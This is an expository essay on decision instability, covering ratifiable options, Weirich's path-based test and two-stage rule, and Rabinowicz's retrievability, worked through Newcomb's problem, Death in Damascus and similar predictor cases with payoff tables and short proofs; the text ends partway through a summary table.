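# Returning to an earlier decision after revising it: deliberation, self-modification and training

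## Why a decision can undermine itself

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its options will bring. The textbook agent compares the options, picks the one with the best prospects, and acts. In some problems, though, picking an option gives the agent new information that makes another option look better. Switching gives it more information, which may make it want to switch again. Weirich (1988) calls this decision instability in *Hierarchical Maximization of Two Kinds of Expected Utility*.

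Suppose such an agent settles on an option, sees from its own choice that another is better, and switches. Can more reasoning of the same kind return it to the first option? If so, was anything wrong with that option? The philosophers Paul Weirich and Wlodek Rabinowicz gave different answers in the second half of the 1980s, both using tools and examples that others had already introduced.

### Expected utility on a supposition

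Take an agent with finitely many options, where the payoff of each option depends on some state of the world that the agent cannot influence. The expected utility of an option o is the average of its payoffs over the states, with each payoff weighted by how probable the agent thinks that state is:

EU(o) = Σ P(s) · u(o, s)

Here s ranges over the states, P(s) is the agent's probability for s, and u(o, s) is the payoff of option o in s. An option that pays 10 in a state with probability 0.3, and 2 otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. The standard advice is to choose an option with the highest expected utility.

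Now let the agent suppose that it is going to choose some particular option o, and ask how every option looks from there. The supposition leaves the payoffs alone. It may well change the probabilities, because what one is about to do can be a clue to what the world is like. Write EU_o(o') for the expected utility of o' on the supposition that the agent chooses o:

EU_o(o') = Σ P(s | o) · u(o', s)

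The subscript fixes the beliefs and the option in brackets fixes the payoffs. So EU_o(o) is what the agent expects to get if it goes through with o, while EU_o(o') is what it would expect from doing o' instead, given the beliefs that go with choosing o. The notation comes from Weirich's *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986). His formula is more general, since it lets options influence states and choices alter the agent's desires as well as its beliefs, but it reduces to the same sum in the problems below.

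If a choice is not evidence about the states, P(s | o) equals P(s), so EU_o equals EU. EU and EU_o differ when the choice is evidence about a state that it does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives an ordinary example of such evidence, a coin with an unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, heads becomes more probable on the next toss, even though the first toss does not affect the second. A choice can be evidence in the same way if the choice and the state have a common cause. The usual candidate is a feature of the agent's psychology that produces the choice and that someone else has already observed.

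The agent's current expected utilities are in fact a blend of the suppositional ones. If it gives probability p(o) to ending up with o, then

EU(o') = Σ p(o) · EU_o(o')

where the sum runs over the options. As the agent grows surer that it will choose one of them, the weight shifts to the values with that option in the subscript, and the ranking it started with can reverse. (The blend needs an agent that has probabilities for its own acts. Isaac Levi denied that a deliberating agent can have them. James Joyce answered that it can, and that causal decision theory can do without them anyway.)

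### Newcomb's problem

The best-known choice of this kind comes from the physicist William Newcomb. An agent may take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already guessed what the agent will do. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced the problem to philosophers, with a predictor whose guess is almost certainly correct.

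| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take two boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, whatever the agent does, and count a dollar as one unit of utility. The definition of EU_o(o') then gives four numbers:

| | Expected utility of one box | Expected utility of two boxes |
|---|---|---|
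| Supposing the agent takes one | 990,000 | 991,000 |
| Supposing the agent takes two | 10,000 | 11,000 |

Decision theorists disagree about which of these numbers to compare. Evidential decision theorists rate each option by the payoff they would expect on learning that they had chosen it, so they compare $990,000 with $11,000 and take one box. They would do the same with any predictor more than 50.05 percent accurate. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) is the standard statement of this view. Sobel (1986) notes in *Metatickles and Ratificationism* that the conditional probabilities in Jeffrey's rule measure what an act is evidence for, which need not match what it causes. Causal decision theorists rate each option by what it would cause. Because the prediction has already been made, they use the same probabilities for the two states whichever option they are evaluating, and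 taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead whatever those probabilities are. One-boxers point out that they tend to leave with the million. Causal decision theorists usually reply that the problem rewards an irrational act, and that a one-boxer who got the million would have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes.

Ellery Eells argued that causal and evidential reasoning disagree less than they seem to. An agent who knows its own beliefs and desires already knows the common cause of its choice and the prediction. Its choice therefore gives it no further evidence about the prediction, and evidential reasoning also recommends taking both boxes. Critics answered that real agents often lack this self-knowledge, or do not know how their beliefs and desires produce their choices. This objection seems right, but Eells's argument still shows that instability can arise only for an agent whose choice gives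 it new evidence.

### Ratifiable options

Newcomb's problem persuaded Jeffrey that the evidential rule sometimes picks the wrong act. In the second edition of his book, in 1983, he tried to repair the rule without bringing in causes. His idea was that an agent should make decisions that it can ratify: the chosen act should have the highest expected desirability by the probabilities the agent thinks it would have if it had finally decided on that act. Jeffrey left this informal. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives what he takes to be the only formal definition that makes sense. In Weirich's notation, an option o is ratifiable if and only if

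EU_o(o) ≥ EU_o(o') for every option o'.

The repair relies on causal notions more than Jeffrey had hoped. The definition requires a list of states that the agent's acts do not influence, and Skyrms observes that deciding which states belong on it is a causal judgment.

In the table of four numbers, the test compares entries within a row. If the agent takes two boxes, two-boxing is worth 11,000 and one-boxing would be worth 10,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable. If it takes one box, one-boxing is worth 990,000 and two-boxing would be worth 991,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. The agent therefore expects 11,000 from the option that passes and 990,000 from the option that fails. Ratifiability means only that the agent, having chosen an option, would see no better alternative, so it doesn't measure how well the agent fares.

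Skyrms shows why ratifiable options are attractive. If an agent picks one and then takes account of having picked it, that option maximizes expected utility according to the agent's resulting beliefs.

### A problem with nothing to ratify

Some problems have no ratifiable option. Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave the most famous example in 1978, based on an old story. In the version in Arbital's *Death in Damascus*, a man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death is waiting because their appointment was always there. In the decision problem, Death is a reliable predictor who goes wherever he expects the man to be. The man can stay in Damascus (A) or go to Aleppo (B), and a and b are the corresponding predictions.

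| | a (Death expects A) | b (Death expects B) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 0 |

One can read the numbers as 10 for escaping Death and 1 for meeting him, minus 1 for the price of the camel. They are a reconstruction that fits the one quantitative fact Weirich reports about his version of the case, which is that A and B look equally good to an agent who assigns probability 5/9 to a and 4/9 to b. (Both are then worth 5.) Other payoffs also fit, such as 2 and 10 in the top row and 10 and 0 in the bottom row. The argument requires only that B is better if Death expects A, and A is better if Death expects B.

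Suppose the agent starts out thinking that it is equally likely to choose either option, and therefore that Death is equally likely to be in either place. Then A is worth 5.5 and B is worth 4.5, so the agent leans towards staying. But if it settles on A, it becomes confident that Death expects A. Now EU_A(A) = 1 and EU_A(B) = 9, so B, going to Aleppo, looks far better. If it settles on B, it becomes confident that Death expects B, and A looks far better, since EU_B(B) = 0 and EU_B(A) = 10. Neither option is ratifiable. These figures assume a perfect predictor, but a much weaker one is enough. If Death is right with probability r whichever option the agent takes, neither option is ratifiable when r exceeds 5/9, which is only a little better than a coin toss.

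Harper's answer was to let the agent randomize. An even lottery between A and B is ratifiable, provided the predictor can foresee that the agent will use a lottery but not how it will turn out. Weirich ruled this out by assuming that the agent cannot randomize, or is heavily penalized for doing so. Harper regarded such cases as pathological and did not think a decision rule had to cover them. Weirich disagreed. He thought A was plainly the rational choice here, and he wanted a rule that could account for it. He pointed out that the option that beats A is not ratifiable either. The same is true of the option that beats B, so this cannot be the whole case for A. But it does suggest that an objection to an option may carry less weight if it comes from an option that is itself open to objection.

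Requiring a decision to be ratifiable has a worse consequence than failing to recommend an option. *Back to ratificationism?* (Schwarz 2014) illustrates this with a case modelled on one by Skyrms. The agent may open a black box, a white box, or neither, and a predictor has filled the boxes according to its guess about what the agent will do. Payoffs are in dollars.

| | Predictor expected black | Predictor expected white | Predictor expected neither |
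|---|---|---|---|
| Open black | 2 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Open white | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Open neither | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

An agent set on opening the black box would rather open the white one, and vice versa. An agent set on opening neither box believes that both are empty, so it still prefers the cent. Opening neither is therefore the only ratifiable option, though with an accurate predictor either box would have brought at least a dollar. Schwarz suggests that remaining undecided between the boxes should itself count as an option, in which case it is ratifiable and better than the cent. He is not sure what to say if the agent dislikes indecision or someone punishes the agent for it.

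### Options joined by arrows

A diagram with a point for each option helps to sort these cases. An arrow goes from o to o' whenever o' is better than o on the supposition that the agent chooses o (EU_o(o') > EU_o(o)). A ratifiable option is a point with no outgoing arrows.

- Newcomb's problem: one box → two boxes
- Death in Damascus: A → B and B → A
- Schwarz's boxes: black → white and white → black, with neither box standing apart

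Following an arrow means revising a choice from one option to another, which does not change the prediction. A man who goes from A to B and back to A in his head changes only his evidence about where Death is, not where Death actually is. He also doesn't receive the gains that prompted each revision. The step from A to B looks like an improvement from 1 to 9, but if Death has correctly predicted where his deliberation will stop, he ends up with either 1 or 0.

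One-boxing and staying in Damascus both fail Jeffrey's test because an agent that decides on either then has reason to switch. An agent that switches from one-boxing to two-boxing has no reason to switch again, but an agent that decides to leave Damascus then has the same kind of reason to go back to staying. With three or more options, an agent may return to its first decision by way of options it wasn't considering when it gave that decision up, or it may reach options from which further revision never leads back.

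We can ask whether an arrow leaves an option, and also whether further arrows lead back to it. An option passes Weirich's 1986 test if every rival that beats it leads back to it. In *Stable and Retrievable Options* (1989), where "stable" means ratifiable, Rabinowicz proposed a different property, retrievability, which also depends on getting back to the option. He had already argued in *Ratifiability and stability* (1988) that ratifiability gives an agent no reason for or against an option.

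An arrow may represent a change of mind within one deliberation, or a step in which an agent rewrites its own policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation. It may also represent a training step, in which a process outside the agent makes the change.

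## Weirich's test: does a path lead back?

Under Jeffrey's test, an option fails as soon as some rival looks better to an agent that has settled on it. Weirich also asks what happens after the switch. His 1986 paper uses three definitions:

- There is a *path of weak improvement* from o' to o if a series of options starts with o' and ends with o, and each option after the first is at least as good as its predecessor, on the supposition that the agent chooses the predecessor. So EU_x(y) ≥ EU_x(x) whenever y comes directly after x.
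- An option o' *opposes* o if EU_o(o') > EU_o(o) and no path of weak improvement leads from o' back to o.
- An option is *unopposed* if no option opposes it.

A rival counts against o only if it is strictly better, but each step on the way back to o may go to any option that is no worse than the current one, even if a third option would be better still. The agent judges each step using the beliefs that go with the option it has just reached.

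No rival beats a ratifiable option, so every ratifiable option is unopposed. Some unopposed options are not ratifiable, which is why being unopposed is also called "weak ratifiability" or "path-based ratifiability".

Weirich assumes that thought is instantaneous and that the agent knows every a priori truth, so working through these comparisons takes no time and gives the agent no new information. A path is therefore a fact about how the options compare, and the agent does not have to go through it step by step. He does not assume that the agent knows what it will choose, or that it knows it will choose rationally.

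### Why a circle is no objection

An agent can ignore some rivals because pursuing them is futile. Weirich starts with an agent that aims at the best consequences it can bring about. A better rival normally gives such an agent a good reason to switch. But if pursuing the aim from option o leads through other options and eventually back to o, the pursuit achieves nothing by the aim's own standard. In Weirich's terms, o then satisfies the aim without attaining it.

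*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) adapts a story by Reed Richter that shows how such a pursuit can leave someone worse off. A man is halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour from either city. He has five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still outside. As he walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, so he turns round. He spends four hours going back and forth, getting thirsty and tired, and then heads for whichever city is closer. Each turn was an improvement according to his beliefs at the time, but he would have been better off never turning round.

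Gibbard and Harper accepted the instability. Whatever convinces the man that he will end up in Aleppo also suggests that Damascus is safer, but they attributed this strangeness to the case, not the theory. Meacham reports an opposing argument from Richter and from Weirich's earlier article *Decision Instability* (1985). An agent should generally be able to know what it will do without being irrational, but in an unstable problem it cannot both know this and maximize causal expected utility. The 1986 test removes the conflict because a man who ignores futile incentives can be certain that he will stay in Damascus and then do so.

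The futility argument is convincing when there are two options and each sends the agent to the other. With more options, the definitions cover cases that the argument does not. Suppose that an accurate predictor has guessed the agent's choice among X, Y and Z, with these payoffs:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Y | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 3 | 4 |

If the agent settles on X, it would rather have Y. If it settles on Y, it would rather have X, but it would like Z even more. If it settles on Z, it wants to stay there. X is unopposed by Weirich's definition, because Y is the only option that beats X and a path leads from Y back to X. The definition requires only that such a path exists, and an agent may have no inclination to take it. An agent that leaves X and always moves to the option that looks best goes to Y, then to Z, and never returns. Its incentive to leave X was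 not futile, since following it brought the agent to an option it had no wish to leave. One could still defend X because it yields 5 when the agent chooses it, while Z yields 4, but that would be a different argument.

### Some option always survives

Weirich proves that every decision problem with finitely many options has at least one unopposed option. The proof is a search that starts from any option, o1. If nothing opposes o1, the search is over. If some option o2 opposes o1, then by definition no path leads from o2 to o1. So o1 cannot oppose o2. To do so, o1 would have to be better than o2 on the supposition that the agent chooses o2, and that would be a one-step path from o2 to o1.

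Suppose that o3 opposes o2, so that no path leads from o3 to o2. No path can lead from o3 to o1 either. If one did, the agent could extend it to o2, because o2 is better than o1 on the supposition of o1. So neither o1 nor o2 can oppose o3. The same reasoning applies to o4 and every later option. Any option that opposes the latest one must be new, so a search through a finite set must end at an unopposed option.

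A set of options is a closed group if revision can lead from any member to any other but never out of the set. Every finite problem has at least one closed group, which may contain just one option. Every member of a closed group is unopposed, because any option that beats it is also in the group, and so a path leads back. In the example above, Z is a closed group on its own. X is also unopposed, though it belongs to no closed group.

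The proof works only if the number of options is finite. Meacham describes an agent that can name any natural number and receives that many dollars. Each number is worse than the next, and no series of weak improvements leads from a larger number back to a smaller one, so every option has a rival that opposes it.

Weirich wants at least one option to survive his test in every finite problem because he assumes, as he states in the preface to *Equilibrium and Rationality* (1998), that an agent has a rational choice in every choice situation. Jeffrey's requirement conflicts with this assumption if the agent must always choose a ratifiable option, since some problems have none.

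But the theorem is only about the existence of an unopposed option. It does not imply that an agent can return to every option it gives up, and Newcomb's problem is a counterexample. An agent that settles on one box would rather take two, since two-boxing is worth 1,000 more whatever it believes about the prediction.

The last step of any path back to one-boxing would have to start from the only other option, two-boxing, and that step is always a loss of 1,000. Two-boxing therefore opposes one-boxing, and no amount of further deliberation of this kind can return the agent to it. (Adding a third option can create a way back, and the test may then pass an option that a rival beats in every state.)

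### The two-stage rule

Several options may be unopposed, so the test does not always settle what to do. Weirich's full rule is to discard every option that some rival opposes, then choose from the rest an option o with the highest EU_o(o), the expected utility of o given that the agent chooses it.

The two stages correspond to two goals a decision might have. One, the goal of causal decision theory, is to bring about the best consequences, holding fixed everything that happened before the choice. The other is to have the best life overall, including the earlier events that go together with the choice. To evaluate an option by this second goal, Weirich goes back to a time before the agent was disposed to choose either way, supposes the option, and reconstructs events from there. The reconstruction includes the disposition that would lead to the choice and the prediction based on that disposition.

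Weirich thinks that neither goal is enough. The first can make the verdict depend on how the agent was already inclined to act, because an option may be best only for an agent disposed to take it. The second ignores what the choice causes and leads to one-boxing. His compromise gives priority to causes and uses the second goal only to choose among the options that remain. In Newcomb's problem only two-boxing remains, so the rule never compares the 990,000 a one-boxer expects with the 11,000 a two-boxer expects. A committed one-boxer will reject that order of priority, which Weirich defends with the familiar causal case against evidential decision theory.

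In Death in Damascus, supposing that the man will take either option makes the other one better, so both are unopposed. With the payoffs used earlier and a perfect predictor, staying is worth 1 supposing he stays, and going to Aleppo is worth 0 supposing he goes. The rule therefore selects staying, since he expects to die either way and staying saves him the price of the camel.

Skyrms's Nice Demon case needs only the second stage. In it, a demon has predicted which of two acts the agent will choose and has arranged for the agent to get a reward if the prediction is right.

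| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 |

An agent that settles on either option does not want to switch, so A and B are both ratifiable and both unopposed. But an agent that chooses A expects 1 and an agent that chooses B expects 2, so the rule selects B.

The Shell Game, also from Skyrms, is more controversial because the rule selects an unratifiable option over a ratifiable one. The agent takes one of three shells, A, B or C, and keeps the money under it. Harper's *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory* (1986) gives the amounts. If the predictor expects A, it puts ten cents under A and nothing under the others. If it expects B, it puts $10 under B and $100 under C. If it expects C, it puts $20 under C and $200 under B.

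| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 200 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 20 |

A is ratifiable because an agent that settles on it believes the other shells are empty. An agent that settles on B would rather have C, and one that settles on C would rather have B. B and C therefore lead back to each other, and all three options are unopposed. If chosen, A is worth ten cents, B $10 and C $20, so the rule selects C. The agent will then believe that it could have had $200 by taking B. Weirich accepts this because an agent that acted on that belief would have an equally good reason to go back to C, and he thinks C is plainly the rational choice.

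Being unopposed is a weak reason to choose an option. In a case by Richter that Harper discusses, the agent expects a partner to choose whatever it chooses. If both take the first option the agent gets 10, if both take the second it gets −1,000, and if they differ it gets 100. Choosing either option gives the agent a reason to switch to the other, so a path away from the second option leads back to it. The second option is therefore unopposed, even though the agent is almost certain to lose 1,000 by choosing it. The second stage excludes it, and the rule selects the first option, as Richter thought it should.

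The rule also works without a predictor. Joyce (2009) discusses Murder Lesion, a case in which an agent must decide whether to shoot someone. Shooting ends in punishment (−10) if the agent has a certain lesion and in a golden age (10) if it does not, while refraining is worth 0 either way. People with the lesion are much more likely to shoot. The agent initially assigns a probability of 0.3 to having the lesion, so shooting has an expected value of 4 and looks better than refraining. The probability rises to 0.75 if it shoots and falls to 0.125 if it refrains.

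If the agent supposes that it will shoot, shooting is worth −5 and refraining is better, at 0. If it supposes that it will refrain, shooting is worth 7.5 and refraining is worse. Both options are unopposed, and the rule selects refraining because 0 is more than −5. That verdict is contested, though many people would welcome it. According to Joyce, Andy Egan claims that causal decision theory requires the agent to shoot and that refraining is the only rational act. Joyce rejects both claims.

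### Harper's rule and the complaints against it

Weirich developed his rule as an alternative to one in Harper's *Ratifiability and Causal Decision Theory* (1985). Harper tells the agent to discard every unratifiable option and choose, from the rest, one with the highest causal expected utility given the agent's current beliefs. He defends the first step by pointing out that committing to an unratifiable option gives the agent evidence that the commitment is irrational.

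Harper relies heavily on lotteries over options. In the Shell Game, a suitable lottery between B and C is ratifiable and worth about $73, if the predictor can foresee which lottery the agent will use but not how it will turn out. A is ratifiable too, but by the agent's current beliefs either B or C is worth more than A unless the agent is over 99.86 percent sure that the predictor expected A. Harper considers the lottery the intuitively rational choice. He sees nothing suspicious in needing lotteries, since game theory relies on them for the same purpose. He also argues that the agent doesn't need a coin, because the agent is itself a chance device if its reasoning leaves it balanced between two options and something forces it to choose.

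Weirich's first complaint is that Harper's rule relies on out-of-date beliefs. Suppose that just before choosing in the Nice Demon, the agent is 0.9 confident that the demon predicted A. A is then worth 0.9 and B is worth 0.2, so Harper's rule selects A. But if the agent chose B, it would learn from its choice that the demon had predicted B and would expect 2. Weirich therefore compares ratifiable options by the beliefs the agent would have on choosing each of them. He concedes that Harper's verdict may be plausible if thinking takes time. The complaint depends on the assumption that the agent can use the information in its decision as it decides.

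The second complaint does not depend on that assumption. If the agent has no lotteries available, Harper's rule selects nothing in Death in Damascus, and in the Shell Game it selects the ten cents. Harper says he has "no qualms" about the first result. Schwarz illustrates why it is unsatisfying with a variant in which Death predicts correctly only 60 percent of the time, but Death's sister immediately kills anyone who remains undecided. It seems the man should pick a city, yet neither choice is ratifiable. With the payoffs used earlier, staying is worth 4.6 to an agent that stays and going is worth 3.6 to an agent that goes, so Weirich's rule selects staying.

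Meacham also objects that adding lotteries changes the decision problem. The man in Death in Damascus originally had two options and almost no chance of surviving. With a coin whose result Death cannot foresee, he has infinitely many options and an even chance. This seems right, but it is no reason to ignore a lottery that is available to the agent. Weirich's rule can treat it as one more option. An even lottery is worth 5 wherever Death goes, so the rule would rank it above staying, which is worth 1. The disagreement between Weirich and Harper is therefore about agents that cannot randomize, and for them Weirich's rule has the advantage of giving an answer.

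In 1988 Weirich restated his proposal as maximizing a new, backtracking expected utility among the options that are "causally ratifiable". He again proved that it yields a solution in every finite problem. Jeffrey's ratifiability test does not guarantee a solution, so "causally ratifiable" must include some options that Jeffrey's test rules out.

### Eells's objection

Ellery Eells (1985) challenged the verdict in cases like the Shell Game in *Weirich on decision instability*, a reply to Weirich's *Decision Instability*. He presented a problem with a similar structure in which he thought Weirich's principle did not select the rational choice. Weirich answered in a note to the 1986 paper that intuitions like those about the Shell Game support the principle in Eells's case too.

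The reply is brief and will not persuade anyone who lacks the intuition. Someone who thinks an agent should never choose an option it would immediately regret will not be persuaded by a second case in which the regretted option has the higher payoff. The proof that an unopposed option exists does not help either, since in the Shell Game the ratifiable option A is also unopposed. The second stage of the rule separates A from C, and its support is the idea that an agent should care about its life as a whole when considerations about consequences are circular. Causal decision theorists might accept the futility argument and still reject this idea, because it brings back the kind of evaluation they reject in Newcomb's problem.

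### From decisions to games

Weirich later applied the futility argument to games between rational players, with no predictor involved, in *Reasons and Incentives*, a chapter of *Equilibrium and Rationality* (1998). In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. The player who wants a match cannot randomize, and knows that the opponent can anticipate the choice by replicating the reasoning behind it. If the player shows heads, the opponent will have foreseen this and shown tails, so tails would have been better. By the same reasoning, if the player shows tails, heads would have been better.

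Weirich concludes that an incentive to switch is not always a sufficient reason to switch. He calls a decision incentive-proof if the agent has no incentive to depart from it, and self-supporting if the agent has no sufficient reason to. Rational decisions must be self-supporting, but they need not be incentive-proof. Pursuing the player's incentive is futile because it leaves the player with an incentive to switch again. This futility is cognitive rather than causal, since nothing prevents the player from turning the coin over, and given what the player believes, turning it over would win.

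This version of the argument fits the X, Y and Z example better than the 1986 definitions do. An agent that follows its incentives from X through Y to Z ends up with no further incentive, so its pursuit is not futile in the 1998 sense, even though a path leads back from Y to X.

The distinction leads to a new kind of equilibrium. In the usual kind, a Nash equilibrium, no player would gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Matching Pennies has no such equilibrium if the players cannot randomize, because whichever coins they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side. Weirich (1998), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, calls a strategy strategically self-supporting if the player has no sufficient incentive to switch, given that the player adopts it. A strategic equilibrium is a profile (one strategy for each player) in which every strategy is strategically self-supporting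 given the profile. He shows that all the games he treats have one. *Equilibrium and Rationality* also contains a procedure for finding them in ideal games where each player chooses a strategy once and for all.

As with unopposed options, showing that an equilibrium exists does not settle which one to choose. Weirich notes that players may have a sufficient reason to move from one strategic equilibrium to a better one even if no player has an individual incentive to move. A strategic equilibrium is therefore only a candidate for a full equilibrium, in which no player has a sufficient reason of any kind to switch. Skyrms suggests treating the demon in the Nice Demon problem as a second player who wants to match the agent's choice, which gives the problem the same structure. The players may coordinate on A or on B, and neither would gain by deviating alone, but the agent gets twice as much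 if they coordinate on B.

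## Rabinowicz's retrievability, and which decisions have it

Weirich's test excludes one-boxing in Newcomb's problem because no path leads back to it from two-boxing. But paths in his sense are easy to find, since their steps need not go to the best option. In 1989 Rabinowicz argued that Weirich's proposal conflicts with dominance, the principle that an agent should not choose an option if another has a better outcome in every state.

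### How a dominated option can pass

This example, which is not Rabinowicz's, illustrates the objection. A perfect predictor has guessed which of A, B or C the agent will choose.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 1 |

B's payoff is 1 higher than A's in every column. If the agent settles on A, B is better, by 6 to 5. If it settles on B, C is better, by 3 to 2. If it settles on C, A is better, by 2 to 1. So B, C, A is a path of weak improvement, and B does not oppose A. No other option is better than A on the supposition that the agent chooses A, so A is unopposed. B and C are unopposed too. The second stage of Weirich's rule then compares 5 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, and selects A.

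Without C, this would be a small Newcomb problem between A and B, and the rule would select B. Adding C makes the rule select A instead, even though the agent doesn't choose C.

The same trick works on Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent may take an envelope instead of any box. The envelope contains $2,000 if the predictor expected two-boxing and is empty otherwise. The opaque box is empty if the predictor expected the agent to take the envelope. An agent who intends to take both boxes would prefer the envelope. An agent who intends to take the envelope believes that the envelope and the opaque box are both empty, so taking only the opaque box is no worse. A path therefore leads from two-boxing back to one-boxing, and Weirich's rule recommends one-boxing.

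An evidential decision theorist takes one box anyway and can accept this result. Weirich cannot easily accept it, because he rejects one-boxing in the original problem. Some two-boxers allow exceptions to dominance, but they would still have to explain why the envelope should make a difference.

The futility argument does not explain it. An agent that leaves A and always moves to the best option goes to B, then to C, then back to B. It never returns to A, because B is better than A whatever the agent believes. Weirich's later account of futility in *Reasons and Incentives* may not help either. The agent always has an incentive to move, so on a simple reading leaving A is futile, even though B would certainly have been better.

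### Requiring the best step

The step from C to A causes the problem. It is an improvement, but an agent that has settled on C would do better to move to B. A best step is a move to an option with maximum expected utility, supposing the agent has settled on its current option. If several options tie, a best step may go to any of them. A best-step path consists only of best steps.

Rabinowicz proposed two replacements for Weirich's test: moderate stability and retrievability. The abstract of his paper describes how they relate to each other and to dominance but does not define them. The following definitions are reconstructions that fit those claims, and his own wording may differ:

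- An option is *moderately stable* if a path of weak improvement leads back to it from every rival that beats it, and the last step of that path is a best step.
- An option is *retrievable* if a best-step path leads to it from every other option.

Both properties exclude dominated options. Suppose that B pays more than A in every state. Then for any option x,

EU_x(B) − EU_x(A) = Σ P(s | x) · [u(B, s) − u(A, s)] > 0

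because every term in square brackets is positive. A is therefore never best on any supposition, so no best step leads to it. A cannot be retrievable, and it cannot be moderately stable either, since B beats it and no path back to it can end with a best step. In the example, B and C have both properties. Weirich's second stage would then select B, which is worth 2 to an agent that chooses it.

Moderate stability adds a condition on the last step, so it is stronger than being unopposed, as Rabinowicz says it should be. Every stable (ratifiable) option is moderately stable, since no rival beats it. Every retrievable option is moderately stable too, because a best-step path is also a path of weak improvement and ends with a best step.

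Moderate stability also keeps the main attraction of Weirich's test, which is that some option always passes. If x is any member of a closed group of options under weak improvement, and y is an option that is best on the supposition of x, then y belongs to the group, and so does every rival that beats y. A path leads from each such rival to x, and the agent can finish with the best step from x to y.

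Requiring every step on the way back to be a best step would also fit the abstract's claims, but some problems would then have no moderately stable option. Here is one, again with a perfect predictor:

| | d | e | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Best steps lead from D to E and back, and from F to G and back. But F beats D and E by 2 to 1 each, and no path of best steps leads from F to either of them. D beats F and G in the same way. So every option is beaten by another from which best steps never lead back to it.

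### Why retrievability and stability are independent

Rabinowicz states that an option can be stable without being retrievable, and vice versa, and this follows from the reconstruction. In Skyrms's Nice Demon case, where a demon rewards the agent for acting as predicted, A is stable. But an agent that settles on B has no reason to leave, so no best-step path leads from B to A, and A is not retrievable. In Death in Damascus, neither option is stable, but both are retrievable, because an agent that has settled on either city would rather be in the other.

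Whether an option o is stable depends only on what the agent believes on the supposition that it chooses o, while whether o is retrievable depends only on what the agent believes on the supposition that it chooses something else, because a path to o ends when it reaches o. Changing what choosing o is evidence for can therefore affect whether o is stable, but not whether it is retrievable.

The definition of a retrievable option o has to cover returns to o from options that the agent would never have reached from o. If it required a way back only from wherever the agent would go after leaving o, every stable option would count as retrievable, because an agent that has settled on a stable option has no reason to leave it. That would contradict Rabinowicz's claim that stability and retrievability are independent.

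### Two options with the same outcomes

Rabinowicz has another objection to stability, which also applies to moderate stability. He holds that two actions are equally choiceworthy if they would lead to the same outcomes whatever state the world is in. He calls this the condition of indifference.

In one example, a machine has a red button and a blue button and is in one of two states, s or t. The agent can press red with its left hand (A), press red with its right hand (A'), or press blue (B).

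| | s | t |
|---|---|---|
| A: red, left hand | 1 | 0 |
| A': red, right hand | 1 | 0 |
| B: blue | 0 | 2 |

The machine does not register which hand presses the button. But a perfect predictor has put the machine in state s if it predicted A, and in state t if it predicted A' or B.

An agent that settles on A believes the machine is in s. Red is then worth 1 and blue is worth 0, so A is stable. An agent that settles on A' believes the machine is in t and would rather press blue, which is worth 2. It would have no reason to return after switching to B, so B opposes A'. A therefore passes the tests for full, moderate and weak stability, while A' fails all of them, even though A and A' have the same effect in both states.

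Neither A nor A' is retrievable, because no best-step path leads from B to either. B is retrievable because the agent can go directly from A' to B, and can go from A to A', which is equally good on that supposition, and then to B.

The reconstruction satisfies indifference in every finite problem. Suppose that A and A' have the same payoffs in every state and that A is retrievable. Whenever a best step leads to A, an equally good step leads from the same option to A'. So the agent can reach A' from every option other than A by changing the last step of its path to A. If A is best on its own supposition, A' is equally good on that supposition, and the agent can move directly from A to A'. Otherwise, the agent can leave A for some better option, follow the path from there back towards A, and go to A' instead at the last step. A' is therefore retrievable too.

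The proof depends on allowing moves between equally good options. Suppose the predictor puts the machine in state s when it expects B. An agent set on blue would then prefer to press red, with either hand. If the agent could not move from A to the equally good A', A would be retrievable but A' would not, which again violates indifference. If it can, all three options are retrievable.

### When an option is retrievable

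Some problems have no retrievable options, and whether a problem has any depends on its closed groups. The rest of this section considers only revision by best steps, so a closed group is a group of options that are connected by best steps and that no best step leaves. A stable option that is strictly better than its rivals on its own supposition is a closed group by itself.

A finite problem has retrievable options exactly when it has only one closed group, and then the retrievable options are the members of that group. The proof has three parts.

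1. Every option leads into a closed group. Start from any option o. Among o and the options the agent can reach from it, pick an option x from which the agent can reach the fewest options, counting x itself. Let y be any option reachable from x. Everything reachable from y is also reachable from x, and y cannot reach fewer options than x does. So x and y reach exactly the same options, and the agent can return from y to x. The options reachable from x therefore form a closed group.
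2. Two different closed groups have no member in common. From a shared member the agent could reach everything in both groups. Since it cannot leave either of them, the groups would be the same.
3. If there are two or more closed groups, every option lies outside at least one of them. An agent inside that group can never reach the option, so the option is not retrievable. If there is only one closed group, every option leads into it, and from there the agent can reach each member. All of its members are retrievable. No other option is, because no best-step path leaves the group.

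This settles the cases discussed so far. The row for X, Y and Z is the earlier example in which X leads to Y and Y leads to Z.

| Problem | Ratifiable | Unopposed | Moderately stable | Retrievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
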